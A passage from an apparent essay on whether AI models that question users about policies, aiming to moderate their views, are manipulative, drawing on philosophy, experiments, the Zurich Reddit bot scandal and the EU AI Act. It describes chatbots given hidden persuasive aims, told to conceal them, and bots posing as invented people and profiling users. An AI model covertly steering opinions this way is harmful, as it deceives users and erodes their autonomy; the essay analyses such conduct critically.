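On Noggle's view, whether the questioning is manipulative depends on the operator. One operator might think that strong opinions should rest on some grasp of how a policy works, and be content if an expert on emissions trading answered every question and stayed at 7. This operator is pointing out something it considers relevant, which Noggle would call a kind of counsel. A second operator might want everybody at 4 and have the assistant keep questioning the expert until she ran out of answers. This operator is manipulating her, because it is trying to produce doubt that it does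 not think she ought to have. Klenk would distinguish the two operators in much the same way, since only the second would be equally happy with any method that worked.

Noggle notes that it is usually very hard to tell which kind of person one is dealing with, because this requires knowing what they believe and what they think is appropriate for someone else to feel. He therefore suggests encouraging people to examine their own intentions instead of relying on blame or punishment. There may be better evidence with an AI assistant, because operators write much of what they want in the system instructions. An instruction to help people find gaps in their knowledge suggests the first operator. An instruction to keep going until the user chooses the midpoint, like the one given to Walter's bot on Ukraine, suggests the second.

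The difference between the operators is real, but it doesn't fully excuse the sincere one. The woman cannot see the instructions, so the two conversations may look identical to her until she gives an unusually good answer, and she can't tell whether to trust the questions. The sincere operator could easily fix this by telling her what the questions are for.

If the operator refuses because telling her would spoil the effect, the effect depends partly on her not knowing. Some evidence suggests that secrecy can matter a great deal. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some used an interface that pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's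 objective than those of people without the interface.

The result does not apply directly to explanation requests. The interface told people they were being manipulated and explained how, which is much more than stating an aim, and the chatbot was giving bad advice. Noticing a chatbot's political slant did not protect people in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues. Knowing that an assistant has a purpose may therefore protect people less than knowing how it pursues that purpose.

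The attempt to manipulate might also fail. Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if it worked, and they use the term "manipulative practice" for a strategy that one should expect to manipulate people. Since explaining a policy seldom moderates opinions, an operator who secretly wants to moderate them would often be engaged in a manipulative practice that failed. But the questioning would probably still lower people's confidence, and others can tamper with a person's confidence in her own judgement too.

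A hidden aim is therefore enough to make the third case objectionable, and a target set without regard to how well people answer makes it manipulation on nearly any plausible account. How serious the manipulation is depends on other things. Many philosophers think manipulation is wrong unless something outweighs or cancels the wrong, such as the need to find a bomb before it explodes. Making people slightly less sure about carbon permits is not that urgent, and the operator has an honest alternative.

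### Whether a true discovery can manipulate

An operator could argue in its defense that the assistant only asked a question. The woman could not explain what makes the total number of permits fall each year, and she could not have explained it the day before. Nobody lied to her or told her what to conclude. She learned something true about herself by her own effort, and it is hard to see how that could be manipulation.

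The encyclopedia's list of manipulative tactics includes making a person doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the manipulator's advice. That brief description could also fit an assistant that asks someone to explain a policy and then gives her an answer. The difference is that gaslighters try to make people doubt abilities that are sound. If the woman's new doubt is accurate, the assistant has brought her closer to Noggle's ideal of true belief.

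However, the defence works only as far as the discovery is true. The German and Waterloo experiments showed that explaining can leave people underrating themselves or doubting things nobody asked them to explain. After a long round of questions, a person may feel a mix of insight and an exaggerated sense of ignorance.

Even an accurate discovery can mislead if somebody has selected it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a person who mentions recent plane crashes to keep a friend from flying. The crashes happened, but hearing about them makes flying seem more dangerous than it is. A discovery about one's own knowledge can have the same effect. Suppose the woman rates her understanding of cap and trade and of the existing pollution rules at 5 each, but her explanation of either would deserve only a 3. She overrates herself on both, but she is right that she understands them equally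 well. If the assistant asks only about cap and trade, her rating for it falls to 3 while her rating for the existing rules stays at 5.

| | Cap and trade | Existing rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she can really explain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Her ratings before the question | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Her ratings after the question | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Her belief about cap and trade is now correct, but her comparison of it with the existing rules has become wrong. If she tends to trust what she thinks she understands, she now has a bad reason to prefer the existing rules, even though everything she learned along the way was true. The drops in real experiments are much smaller than two points, and the gap would narrow if her doubt spread to the existing rules. Still, the example shows that correcting one belief at a time does not guarantee a more accurate overall picture.

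Timing can mislead in a similar way. Noggle describes a couple, Jack and Jill, deciding whose family to visit over the holidays. Jill is afraid of losing her job, and Jack brings up the layoffs at her company because he expects her to give in if she is anxious. Her fear may be reasonable, and she would have had it anyway, but Jack manipulates her by evoking it when it helps him and is irrelevant to the decision. An assistant could do the same by asking about permits just before it presents its own view of them, or on the day before a vote, when the user has no time to look up the answer.

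Having to start with some question does not justify an operator in choosing the one that will do most damage to a particular opinion. The operator might reply that any question will make one gap in a person's understanding more noticeable than others, just as defenders of nudges point out that something in a cafeteria has to go at eye level. Against this argument, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a man on a crowded subway train who is travelling to a job interview. Passengers are bound to bump into each other, but that does not entitle him to push a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes.

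On Renzo's account, a manipulator normally sets things up so that another person carries out the plan through their own reasoning, so it doesn't help much to say that the woman did the thinking herself. Asking someone to explain something is well suited to this, because people tend to trust conclusions they have reached themselves and may never wonder why they were asked.

The defence therefore succeeds against a charge of lying, but it protects an assistant only if it picks its questions because the answers matter to the user's decision, and not for their effect on her opinion. An operator can tell which kind of assistant it runs by considering whether it would keep the questions if they made opinions more extreme, as may have happened in Hong Kong. If the operator wants people to know what they do and do not understand, it has no reason to stop asking. If it would drop the questions as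 soon as they stopped producing moderate opinions, it was using the user's discovery of her own ignorance only as a means of changing her opinion.

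## Epistemic autonomy, for one person and for a public

An assistant can avoid manipulating people and still leave them worse at thinking for themselves, for example if they stop examining their opinions unless it asks them to. It could also improve their thinking. To judge which has happened, we need to know what thinking for oneself involves, and philosophers disagree about that.

### What thinking for oneself requires

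On the strictest view, epistemic autonomy is self-reliance. In *Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy*, Matheson and Lougheed quote Elizabeth Fricker's description of someone who "takes no one else's word for anything" and accepts only what she has found out for herself. Fricker thinks that anyone like us who tried this would have to be paranoid, deeply incoherent or badly lacking in ability. Asking people to explain how a policy works tests self-reliance, because they have to describe the mechanism without help. Most people would also fail to explain how antibiotics work, but that is no reason for them to stop believing that antibiotics work.

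Another answer is that autonomy means responding to reasons. For Sandy Goldberg, autonomous people decide on the basis of reasons they have, understand why those reasons matter, and could say how they bear on the decision. By this standard, the supporter of cap and trade may be autonomous even if she can't describe the permit market. She understands the reason "Polluters ought to pay" and can connect it to her opinion. "People I trust are in favour" is a weaker reason on Matheson and Lougheed's reading of Goldberg, which requires her to have the reasons themselves and not just a report that somebody has them.

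The third answer is self-governed trust. For Thomas Scanlon, an autonomous person can rely on other people's judgement if she has independent reasons to think it is likely to be correct and weighs it against contrary evidence. Nathan King places autonomy between servility, leaving all one's thinking to others, and isolation, ignoring what other people know. This is the most useful standard for public policy, where nobody can check everything. It lets the woman leave the details of permits to economists if she has some reason to think they know more than she does.

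Many philosophers also think it is fine to trust an archaeologist about the age of a pot, but see a problem with adopting a moral belief because somebody else holds it. If they are right, asking people to explain how a policy works tests the part of a political opinion that they can most reasonably leave to experts.

### Improving people's beliefs without asking them

*Epistemic paternalism* is the practice of interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve what they believe or understand. *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good* (Croce 2020) takes this definition from Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, the best-known defender of the practice. The usual example is a judge who keeps prejudicial evidence from a jury because the jurors are more likely to reach the right verdict without it.

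An assistant that asks people to explain policies, unprompted and for their own good, may be engaging in epistemic paternalism. Jackson, in *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?*, suggests that only significant interference should count, since otherwise a talkative neighbour would be a paternalist. A single question that a person can ignore hardly qualifies, but a long series designed to lower their confidence probably does. Jackson gives the example of a teacher who offers students no new evidence but pushes scepticism until they care more about avoiding false beliefs than about gaining true ones. The students then weigh evidence differently and stop believing many things.

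Jackson also argues that people rarely act for purely epistemic reasons. The judge wants the jurors to believe the truth, but mainly so that they convict the guilty and free the innocent. Likewise, an operator who questions people to calm politics down is acting only partly, if at all, for the sake of their understanding.

Ahlstrom-Vij holds that such interference is justified only if the non-epistemic reasons also favor it or are neutral. The paternalist then doesn't have to weigh true beliefs against, say, peace of mind. Emma Bullock objects that this condition would never be met, because interfering with a competent adult's inquiry violates that person's right to run it, so there is always a reason against interfering. A paternalist could answer that better beliefs improve people's lives overall, but this turns the view into ordinary paternalism, which might equally justify encouraging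 a flattering falsehood that protects someone from depression.

Croce defends a limited form of the practice with cases in which capable adults cannot judge what their own inquiry needs. In one, a recruiter named Jerry is biased against women without knowing it, so his colleague Kate gives him CVs that don't reveal the applicants' sex. Overconfidence, like Jerry's bias, is hard for people to see in themselves. But Kate's interference also protects the applicants. The woman's vote affects other people too, and that may be a reason to question her, but for their good rather than hers.

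Paternalism also faces a practical objection. *Science communication paternalism and spillovers* argues that a justified paternalist must be in an unusually strong position to know better, and that few would-be paternalists are. The operator of an assistant would have to know how the policy works, that the user doesn't know this, and that questioning her will improve her beliefs. The evidence that questioning has this effect is poor, since people who explain something sometimes end up underrating themselves.

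### What accurate confidence is good for

The best argument for explanation requests is that people use their confidence to decide when to find out more. Suppose the woman is about to vote on cap and trade, and would regret a mistaken vote as much as losing two hours. A good guide takes 20 minutes to read and would settle the question for her. Reading it is worthwhile if

chance of being wrong × 120 minutes > 20 minutes

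which is true whenever the chance is greater than one in six. If she puts it at 5% when it is really 30%, she will skip a guide she ought to read. If trying to explain the policy raises her estimate to 20%, she will read it, even though her estimate is still too low.

To decide for themselves whom to trust, people also need to know roughly where their own knowledge ends. Someone who mistakes a guess for knowledge will give that guess too much weight against an economist's advice.

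However, by the same arithmetic, too much doubt can mislead. If the woman's chance of being wrong was 5% all along and the questions made her think it was 30%, she would waste 20 minutes or, worse, give up a sound opinion. She also can't work out who is reliable just from knowing that she is ignorant, so after losing confidence she may defer to whoever answers first. The argument supports showing people how their explanation compares with a correct one much more than it supports only lowering their confidence.

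### Ways that questioning could weaken autonomy

A person who fails to explain how a policy works can end up with the same facts as before but less willing to act on them. If she supported cap and trade because she believed polluters ought to pay, that reason is as good as it was, and holding her opinion less firmly makes her less responsive to that reason. A defender of asking for explanations can reply that she has learned something about herself. This is a good reply if the questions revealed a specific gap that she can now fill, but not if they left her with only general doubt.

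A more serious objection is that the midpoint of a scale is not always the right position. Researchers often treat movement towards it as a success. In Braley's plan for what appears to be the first Stanford experiment, this movement is one of two primary outcomes. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, list more moderate positions among the benefits of deliberation, because they think these come from reflection rather than pressure to conform. But some extreme positions have been right. In the United States in the 1830s, few white people supported the immediate abolition of slavery. Many abolitionists could not have explained, step by step, how the cotton trade would work without slavery. An assistant that asked them to explain it would have found a real gap in their knowledge, but that gap had no bearing on whether slavery was wrong.

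A supporter of moderation can argue that two people at opposite ends of a scale can't both be right, so bringing them closer together might reduce their average error, even if the midpoint isn't true. Suppose one person rates a policy 6 and another rates it 2, and each moves one point towards the middle. Whether their average error falls depends on which rating the evidence best supports.

| Best-supported rating | Errors before | Errors after | Average error |
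|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 → 1 |
| 7 | 1 and 5 | 2 and 4 | 3 → 3 |

Both people end up closer to the best answer if it is 4, but if it is 7, the average error stays the same, because the person who was nearly right moves away from it as the other moves closer. The defence therefore works only if the best answer tends to lie between the two sides, and an assistant cannot assume that about any particular policy.

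Less confident people may also do less in politics, as the 2013 donation experiment hinted. If people who are willing to answer difficult questions become discouraged and withdraw, while those who refuse to answer stay confident, campaigns will be left to people who have not examined their views. Enríquez and colleagues point to evidence that deliberative forums make participants feel more able to influence politics, and the cross-party donations in the Stanford experiments also suggest that reflection need not make people passive. But forums may encourage people because they meet others there and feel heard. Nobody appears to have measured whether explanation requests affect voting or volunteering.

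People may come to rely on the assistant to tell them when to think. *Althea* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's view that responsible judgement must come from the person making it. On this view, a system that gives someone a correct conclusion replaces her judgement instead of supporting it. An assistant that only asks questions avoids this, but it may replace her habit of noticing what needs a second look. Enríquez and colleagues recommend making AI help optional for similar reasons.

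The best reply is that people can learn from the assistant to question themselves, as pupils learn to from teachers. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* describes a study of 94 university students in which those who used a Socratic agent scored higher on their research projects and on reflective thinking. Some said in interviews that it made them less dependent on AI than ordinary chatbots do. A stronger test would be to take the agent away and check whether the students still questioned themselves.

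### Why feeling in control is not enough

*Beyond argumentation* takes participants' equal ratings of control in the Stanford experiments as a sign that the Socratic dialogue preserved their autonomy. The ratings are good evidence that people did not feel pressured. But people can feel that an opinion is their own even when someone else has manipulated them into it.

*Depolarizing American voters* (Strandberg, Olson and colleagues, 2020) showed this with a sleight of hand. Shortly before the 2016 US election, researchers asked people in New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as courage and experience, by marking a line between the two candidates. While each person in the experimental group filled in the form, a researcher secretly made a copy with many of the marks moved towards the middle, then pasted it over the original. When asked to explain some of the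 altered answers, participants corrected only 12% of them. The researchers then told participants that most of their answers were "open-minded", and 94% gave reasons why. Nobody reported suspecting a trick. One man who had strongly favoured Trump explained that he didn't really stand for either candidate.

These people would presumably have given high ratings if asked whether the answers were their own. In an online version with 498 people, acceptance rates were nearly the same among Clinton and Trump supporters. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier Swedish experiment in which researchers changed people's answers on election issues to match the opposing political camp. People detected at most 22% of the changes.

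The New York trick did not make people's ratings of the two candidates' competence more moderate, so it changed what people said about themselves more than what they thought of the candidates. Other studies provide evidence that lasting changes can also escape people's notice.

AI can also change people's attitudes without their noticing. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people in which biased autocomplete suggestions moved writers' attitudes towards the AI's position. Most of the writers noticed neither the bias nor its influence. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had tried warning people about the bias before and after they wrote, and "nothing helped".

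People's feelings about a conversation may even mislead them about whether it respects their autonomy. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites research in which users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked leading them away from reality or from their own values. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which people thought a chatbot that agreed with them was unbiased and one that disagreed was biased, although both were equally slanted. A difficult but fair question could therefore make someone feel less in control than flattery would.

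In the Stanford experiments, the people whose views moderated most were those with little confidence. They may have thought the issue through for the first time, or they may have taken a cue from the AI, as they tend to do from politicians. Equal ratings of control are consistent with both explanations. Researchers could learn more by checking whether people who answered the questions well kept their opinions more often than people who answered badly, and whether people stood by their new opinions after learning how the conversation worked.

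### A comparison with deliberative polls

Another approach is to compare an AI's influence with one that most people would accept. In the Cosmos Institute blog post *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt propose deliberative polls as the standard. In these polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford, a random sample of citizens first give their opinions on a set of proposals. They then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts before giving their opinions again. Kroner Dale and colleagues argue that an AI should influence people's views roughly as such a poll would have done. People could accept this standard without agreeing on which way opinions should move.

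*DeliberationBench* compared the effects of AI conversations with those of four American polls, held between 2019 and 2023 with 2,460 participants. In the new experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. About three quarters discussed a topic from the polls, such as tax reform or emissions targets, and the rest discussed travel. Across 65 proposals, average opinions tended to shift in the same direction after the AI conversations as in the polls, both for US policy (p = .02) and for rules about chatbots (p = .01). People who talked about travel showed no such pattern, but their group was a third as large, so its averages were noisier and a real pattern would have been harder to detect.

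People's opinions moved closer together in the polls but not in the AI conversations. On the US policy questions, answered on a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and was practically unchanged after the AI conversations (up 0.03). The spread of opinions fell in the polls and rose slightly with AI. The researchers suspect that the models told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

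Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also pass this test by moving people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments, and they do not want companies to train models to match the polls. A well-informed model might also fail because it corrected something the poll's participants got wrong. Experts still have to choose what goes into the briefing materials. Polls also become outdated, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

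The test has a particular weakness for assistants that ask people to explain policies. If supporters and opponents both move towards the middle, the average may not change, so comparing average shifts would miss the effect. Comparing the spread of opinions would detect it, but would make the assistant look more like a deliberative poll, even if nobody had learned anything or heard another point of view.

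### A million sources and three companies

People have always influenced each other's opinions, often badly. With many separate influences, though, the errors partly cancel out. Suppose each source of influence moves its listeners' opinions up or down by a random amount, its bias, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. If *n* sources have independent biases and reach equal numbers of people, the standard deviation of the average bias across the public is

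0.3 / √n

For a million sources, such as relatives, colleagues and local newspapers, that is 0.0003 points. For three AI companies, it is about 0.17. Each person is influenced by the same amount in both cases, but with three companies much less of that influence cancels out in the average. If opinions follow a bell curve centred on the midpoint with a standard deviation of 1.5, a shift of 0.17 points would raise support from 50% to about 54.5%, enough to decide a close referendum.

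Real sources are not independent. Relatives watch the same television channels, and AI companies train their models on much of the same text. If every pair of sources has a correlation of *r*, the formula becomes

0.3 × √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

| Number of sources | Independent (r = 0) | Slightly alike (r = 0.01) | Very alike (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

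Even a slight similarity among a million sources makes their average bias a hundred times larger than the simple calculation suggests, so the contrast with human influence is less extreme. It still favours the million sources, unless they are nearly as alike as AI models may be. *DeliberationBench* found that its six models had strikingly similar effects on opinions, and it cites earlier work showing that models' political biases are highly correlated. Having three AI companies may therefore provide little more protection than having one. Someone who hears the same answer from three assistants can easily think it has been independently confirmed, because people tend to treat related sources as independent, a mistake that Enríquez and colleagues call correlation neglect.

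One advantage of concentration is that three companies can correct a known bias far more easily than a million people can. This only helps if someone finds the bias and the companies want to correct it.

### Uniform opinions and assistants with several voices

A shared source could also make people's opinions more alike. If an assistant asks everyone how permits reduce emissions, millions of people may notice that they don't understand the permit price, while nobody wonders who checks that companies report their emissions honestly. People who learn about a policy in different ways have different gaps in their knowledge, so they can point out what others have missed.

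Some designers want AI to bring opinions together. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* criticizes the designers of the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that wrote statements summing up a group's views, for treating agreement as proof that deliberation had worked. Communications of the ACM warns that such a system could become a "consensus machine", partly because participants thought its statements were more neutral than those of human mediators. AI summaries also tend to underrepresent minority views, according to research that Enríquez and colleagues cite. But opinions in *DeliberationBench* became slightly more spread out, which suggests that a single conversation with AI does not make people think alike.

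As one remedy, *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* proposes an assistant that shows several personas side by side, such as a sceptic, an optimist, a fact checker and a philosopher, so that users have to compare answers instead of accepting one. It also describes three ways to make the underlying models more pluralistic. A model could present the whole range of reasonable answers, adopt whatever values a user chooses, or give different answers in proportion to how many people hold each view.

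Several voices can also put more pressure on people, for instance by outnumbering a user when all the personas lean the same way. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* describes an experiment in which a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions on subjects such as self-driving cars more than a single agent did. Younger and less educated people were more susceptible.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) offers some evidence on how people react to plural systems. It compared three ways of turning people's views into an AI policy. In the first, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone. In the second, AI agents representing different people deliberated first, and in the third, the participant joined the discussion directly. The researchers predicted that people would like the single AI least and direct discussion most. Satisfaction differed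 significantly between all three methods, but ratings of fairness did not differ reliably between direct discussion and the agents. Like ratings of control, these ratings measure what people thought of each process and can't show whether it helped anyone think independently.

When a plural assistant asks the supporter of cap and trade to explain the policy, it could include one question that an economist might ask, one that a power station worker might ask and one that an opponent might ask. This would probably reveal more gaps in her understanding than a single line of questioning. But if one model writes all three questions, it may overlook the same things each time. The questions would be more independent if they came from models that different organizations had trained on different material, or from a neighbour who disagrees with her.

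## Disclosure, consent and legal limits

An operator who wants to question people honestly can ask them whether they want their views tested, tell them what the questions are for, put equally hard questions to both sides, make it easy to stop, publish the system instructions and let outsiders check them. Researchers have tested only a few of these precautions, mostly with chatbots that argue rather than ask questions. Most of the evidence is about disclosure, whose effect depends on what people learn from it.

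### Saying that the speaker is an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. This stops people from mistaking a chatbot for a person, but it may not make the chatbot less persuasive.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that experts reject. The researchers told some people they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and in the other beliefs by about 5. These drops did not differ significantly between the two groups. Of those told they were talking to an expert, 45% later described their partner in terms that showed they thought it was human, and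 21% suspected an AI.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for theories about Covid-19. Confidence fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 among people who thought they were talking to a human, such as a journalist. However, the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade, and the researchers didn't exclude similar people from the AI group. The excluded people were similar to the rest in age, education and initial beliefs, which makes this problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

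An AI label may matter when people would otherwise think they were talking to a human. A supporter of cap and trade who opened the assistant herself already knows it is an AI, but she doesn't know why it is asking her about permits.

### Saying what the speaker wants

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the two kinds of disclosure separately. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. It had instructions to persuade them with facts and not to reveal that goal. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the notices differed.

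| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

Labeling the chatbot as an AI made practically no difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to one. Showing people the chatbot's aim and instructions cut its influence in half.

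A one-line statement of purpose might not have the same effect. The researchers had told all three groups that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, so even people who saw no notice had a good idea of the chatbot's purpose. The third group also read that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal, which may have put them off more than the goal itself. The experiment is therefore better evidence for showing people the instructions than for announcing an aim in general terms. An assistant that hadn't been told to hide anything might lose less influence.

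People who had read the instructions also found the conversation more manipulative, argued back more and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. If disclosure is voluntary, secretive operators will avoid the backlash that honest ones face.

A warning can also make people resist accurate information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that every job an immigrant takes is one job fewer for a citizen. GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, argued for the economists' view. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest warning also described the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed him with a politician from that party.

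The chatbot reduced agreement with the mistaken view by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 when people saw no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, when they saw the strongest one. People who had read that warning also wrote and argued more. In contrast, DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a general notice that AI systems can be biased had almost no effect.

Democrats read a warning that ChatGPT leaned right, and Republicans read one that it leaned left, although both groups talked to the same model with the same instructions. A warning can evidently work even if it doesn't accurately describe the conversation that follows, so a campaign could use a false warning to discredit a fair assistant.

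When an assistant asks someone to explain a policy, a useful notice would be true and specific to the conversation. The assistant might say, "I'm asking so that you can check how well you understand this policy. I ask supporters and opponents equally hard questions, and you can stop at any time." No experiment appears to have tested such a notice. It might reassure people, or it might make them wary, so that they defend the policy instead of explaining it.

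### Pointing out manipulation as it happens

Smith and colleagues designed the DISARM interface to annotate a chatbot's messages during the conversation, rather than give one notice at the start. After the chatbot's third reply, the interface shows a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each suspect reply shows the kind of pressure it uses (emotional, cognitive or social). Clicking on the reply highlights the relevant phrase and shows the name of the tactic and the hidden purpose it may serve. A summary, laid out like a nutrition label, counts the tactics used so far.

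People who talked to the manipulative chatbot without DISARM moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief the chatbot was promoting. Those with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their answers. The interface thus protected people's beliefs without making them less sure of themselves, whereas explaining a policy usually makes people less sure.

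However, the chatbot had to choose its tactic and hidden purpose before writing each reply, and the DISARM interface read that plan, which it would not be able to do in ordinary use. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two people who labelled the same 100 replies agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all.

Covert explanation requests would be even harder to detect by highlighting manipulative language. The question "How does the cap lead a power station to burn less coal?" contains no flattery, false urgency or appeal to authority. An honest tutor could ask it, and so could an operator who questions only supporters of the cap. To tell them apart, an interface would need the system instructions and a record of whom the assistant had questioned.

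### The secret experiment on Reddit

A case from 2025 shows that people can agree to be challenged without agreeing to every method of persuasion. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to join these debates for several months. The forum had 3.8 million users, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025).

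The accounts posted more than a thousand comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists some of their invented identities, including a trauma counselor, a sexual assault survivor and a Black critic of Black Lives Matter. Vice's *AI chatbots secretly ran a mind control experiment on Reddit* adds that a separate bot scanned users' profiles to help tailor the comments.

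The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers and told the forum in late April 2025. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but said the subject was important enough to justify doing so. The moderators disagreed and, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), pointed out that OpenAI had used data from the forum in its research "without experimenting on non-consenting human subjects".

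Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval of the study, though the principal investigator received a warning. The university later said it would investigate and review how it assesses such research, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the company said it was making formal legal demands.

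The one point in the researchers' favour is that the forum's users had asked people to change their minds. But those users had agreed to hear arguments from other people, not from bots with made-up life stories. When someone says he survived an assault and describes it, readers reasonably treat his account as evidence, and here the account was false. Users had also not agreed to let a bot search their profiles for ways to persuade them.

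An AI label would have addressed the false identities but not the profiling. Profiling could also be a problem with an assistant that remembers its users. A user who turns on a setting that lets the assistant challenge her views has not agreed to let it search her old conversations for the question most likely to unsettle her.

Researchers can study persuasion without experimenting on people without their consent. Boissin and colleagues misled some people about whether they were talking to an AI, but those people had agreed to take part in a study.

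### Choosing to be challenged

*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a University of Oxford prototype for people who want to be challenged. It is designed for disputes such as those over abortion and war, in which people start from incompatible values and there may be no sensible middle position.

The user picks a topic and narrows it to a specific question. An AI agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for the user to correct. Before the argument begins, a second agent uses the summary to draw up an opposing set of values. This is meant to keep the opponent from drifting towards whatever the user says. A third agent then argues from those values and asks questions. It is instructed to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about what matters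 most. Finally, the system analyses the conversation and shows the user where the sides agreed and differed.

CONSIDER's designers have published its instructions. It is meant to help people understand their own values and the opposing ones, so someone can use it successfully without changing her position. The designers reject movement towards the midpoint as a goal, partly because someone who moves from 7 to 4 may only be tired or deferring to the AI.

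CONSIDER's design could still influence people in ways they don't notice. The last stage rates how much "epistemic humility" the user showed, for example by admitting uncertainty. A user who wants a better rating next time may learn to concede points. Users may also adopt the AI's summary of their beliefs in place of their own words. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues acknowledge this second risk, but they have not yet tested how the tool affects people's views. CONSIDER therefore shows that developers can build an assistant around consent and published instructions, but not that these safeguards work.

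Asking for consent also changes who takes part. People who enjoy having their views tested will volunteer, but those most sure of themselves may not. An operator who wants to change public opinion will see that as a serious drawback, but it matters much less to one who only wants to offer a useful exercise.

Consent also needs to last through the conversation, and people may not object even when something is wrong. Among participants who saw DISARM's warnings, about 40% of messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% confronted the chatbot about its motives. The experiment required at least seven messages, so it can't show how many would have left. But the results suggest that an assistant should offer an obvious way to stop or skip a question, instead of waiting for people to complain. The assistant should also accept a refusal without treating it as a sign of ignorance.

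### What the EU's ban on manipulation covers

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers only practices that meet all of its conditions. The table applies these conditions to an assistant that asks people to explain policies while hiding its aim of making them more moderate.

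| What the ban requires | The assistant with a hidden aim |
|---|---|
| Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Yes |
| The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Arguably, because people can see the questions but not their purpose |
| The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful, since a question may help people see what they don't know |
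| People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made | Only if a changed opinion leads to something like a different vote |
| This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to | Usually not |

The words "aim or effect" mean that an operator can break the law without intending to distort anyone's behaviour. An assistant that learned in training to ask misleading questions could therefore fall under the ban. Disclosure doesn't guarantee compliance, because the Act's preamble also covers techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist.

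The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They are not binding, but they indicate how regulators are likely to interpret it. They cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on factors such as how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it can be undone. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open and respects people's autonomy.

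If the woman's support for cap and trade drops from 6 to 5, she has suffered no obvious harm of these kinds. Any anger she felt on learning why the assistant had questioned her would probably not be enough either. The hidden aim would therefore not break this law, though it would count as manipulation on most philosophers' accounts.

Whether secret persuasion causes significant harm could depend on the subject. If an assistant secretly tried to moderate people's opinions about a medical treatment, some patients who needed it might become doubtful and refuse it. That could easily cause significant harm to their health, whatever the operator intended.

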